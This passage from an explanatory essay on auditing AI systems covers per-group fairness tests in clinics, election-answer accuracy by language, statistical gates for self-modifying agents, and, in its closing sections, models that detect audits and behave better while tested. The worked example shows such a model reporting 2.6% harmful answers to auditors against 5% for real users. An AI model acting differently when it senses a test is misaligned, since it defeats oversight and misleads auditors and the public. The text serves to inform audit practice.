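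But a rule that every clinic must test every model for every group would be impossible to follow. The clinic in the example above would need a year and a half per group, and the developer might release a new version before the clinic finished. Further testing also does not always show whether a disparity is acceptable. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits that keep collecting cases until the evidence is clear. When the true disparity was close to the largest acceptable one, these audits often needed many cases and could run out of budget without an answer. A small clinic that waited for certainty might never adopt a model that would have helped its patients.

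It is more practical to treat a test result as specific to the place and date of the test. The need for a new test then grows with the difference between the old and new settings and with the harm an error would do. Some checks are cheap enough for any clinic, such as counting how many photographs the software rejects or how many patients it flags. The clinic could get error rates for each group from a larger hospital nearby that uses the same software version and equipment and serves similar people. Its own test could then concentrate on the groups in which an earlier audit found a failure, or which no earlier audit covered.

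Setting thresholds locally can also improve accuracy. When Ding and colleagues adjusted their income model once for the whole United States, it was 79.2% accurate, and the rates of positive predictions for Black and White people differed by 0.3 percentage points. Adjusting it separately in each state raised accuracy to 80.2% and kept the gap below one point. But the separate adjustments used large census samples, which a small clinic does not have.

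### Chatbots and other general-purpose models

"Elsewhere" is harder to define for a general-purpose model, because people in the same city use it for different things. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of teachers planning lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software. An overall rate of harmful answers would not describe either group well.

In the 2026 test of election questions, 71% of the answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. At those rates, 69.4% of all answers would be accurate and complete in a county where 10% of voters asked in Spanish and the rest in English, compared with 61.4% in a county where 60% asked in Spanish. This assumes that the questions and models are the same in both counties. The test had no questions in Vietnamese, so it gives no information about voters who ask in that language.

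Audit results also depend on how the questions are worded and on the product around the model. A score on ordinary election questions cannot replace a score on questions built on false claims, and results from the developer interface do not reliably carry over to the public chatbot. A model that can search the web or run programs can succeed or fail in ways that an audit without those tools does not cover, and its search results can change overnight.

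If an agent modifies itself, the deployer may be running a version that no auditor has seen. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* proposes a statistical test that each self-made update must pass before the agent adopts it. The test's guarantee covers only the kinds of task declared in advance, and it depends on sound grading. If another model does the grading, its grades may be biased towards a certain style of answer, so the paper recommends automatic checks with a definite right answer, or people who do not know which version they are grading.

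An auditor who looks for all of these differences can at least see them. A system that behaves differently because it detects the test is a harder problem. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. A language model can deceive an auditor in this way without anyone having planned it. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, with invented names and an obvious right answer, and the written reasoning of some recent models has included statements that a task looked like a test.

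Suppose a model recognises 60% of an auditor's questions as a test. It gives harmful answers to 1% of those questions and to 5% of the questions it takes to be real. The auditor will measure a harmful-answer rate of 2.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%), while ordinary users experience a rate of 5%. Asking ten times as many questions would only make the estimate of 2.6% more precise. Reweighting cannot correct the figure unless the auditor knows which questions the model recognised, and the model's answers may not show this.

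The auditor's best protection is material that does not look like a test, such as real conversations with personal details removed, if the company will share them.
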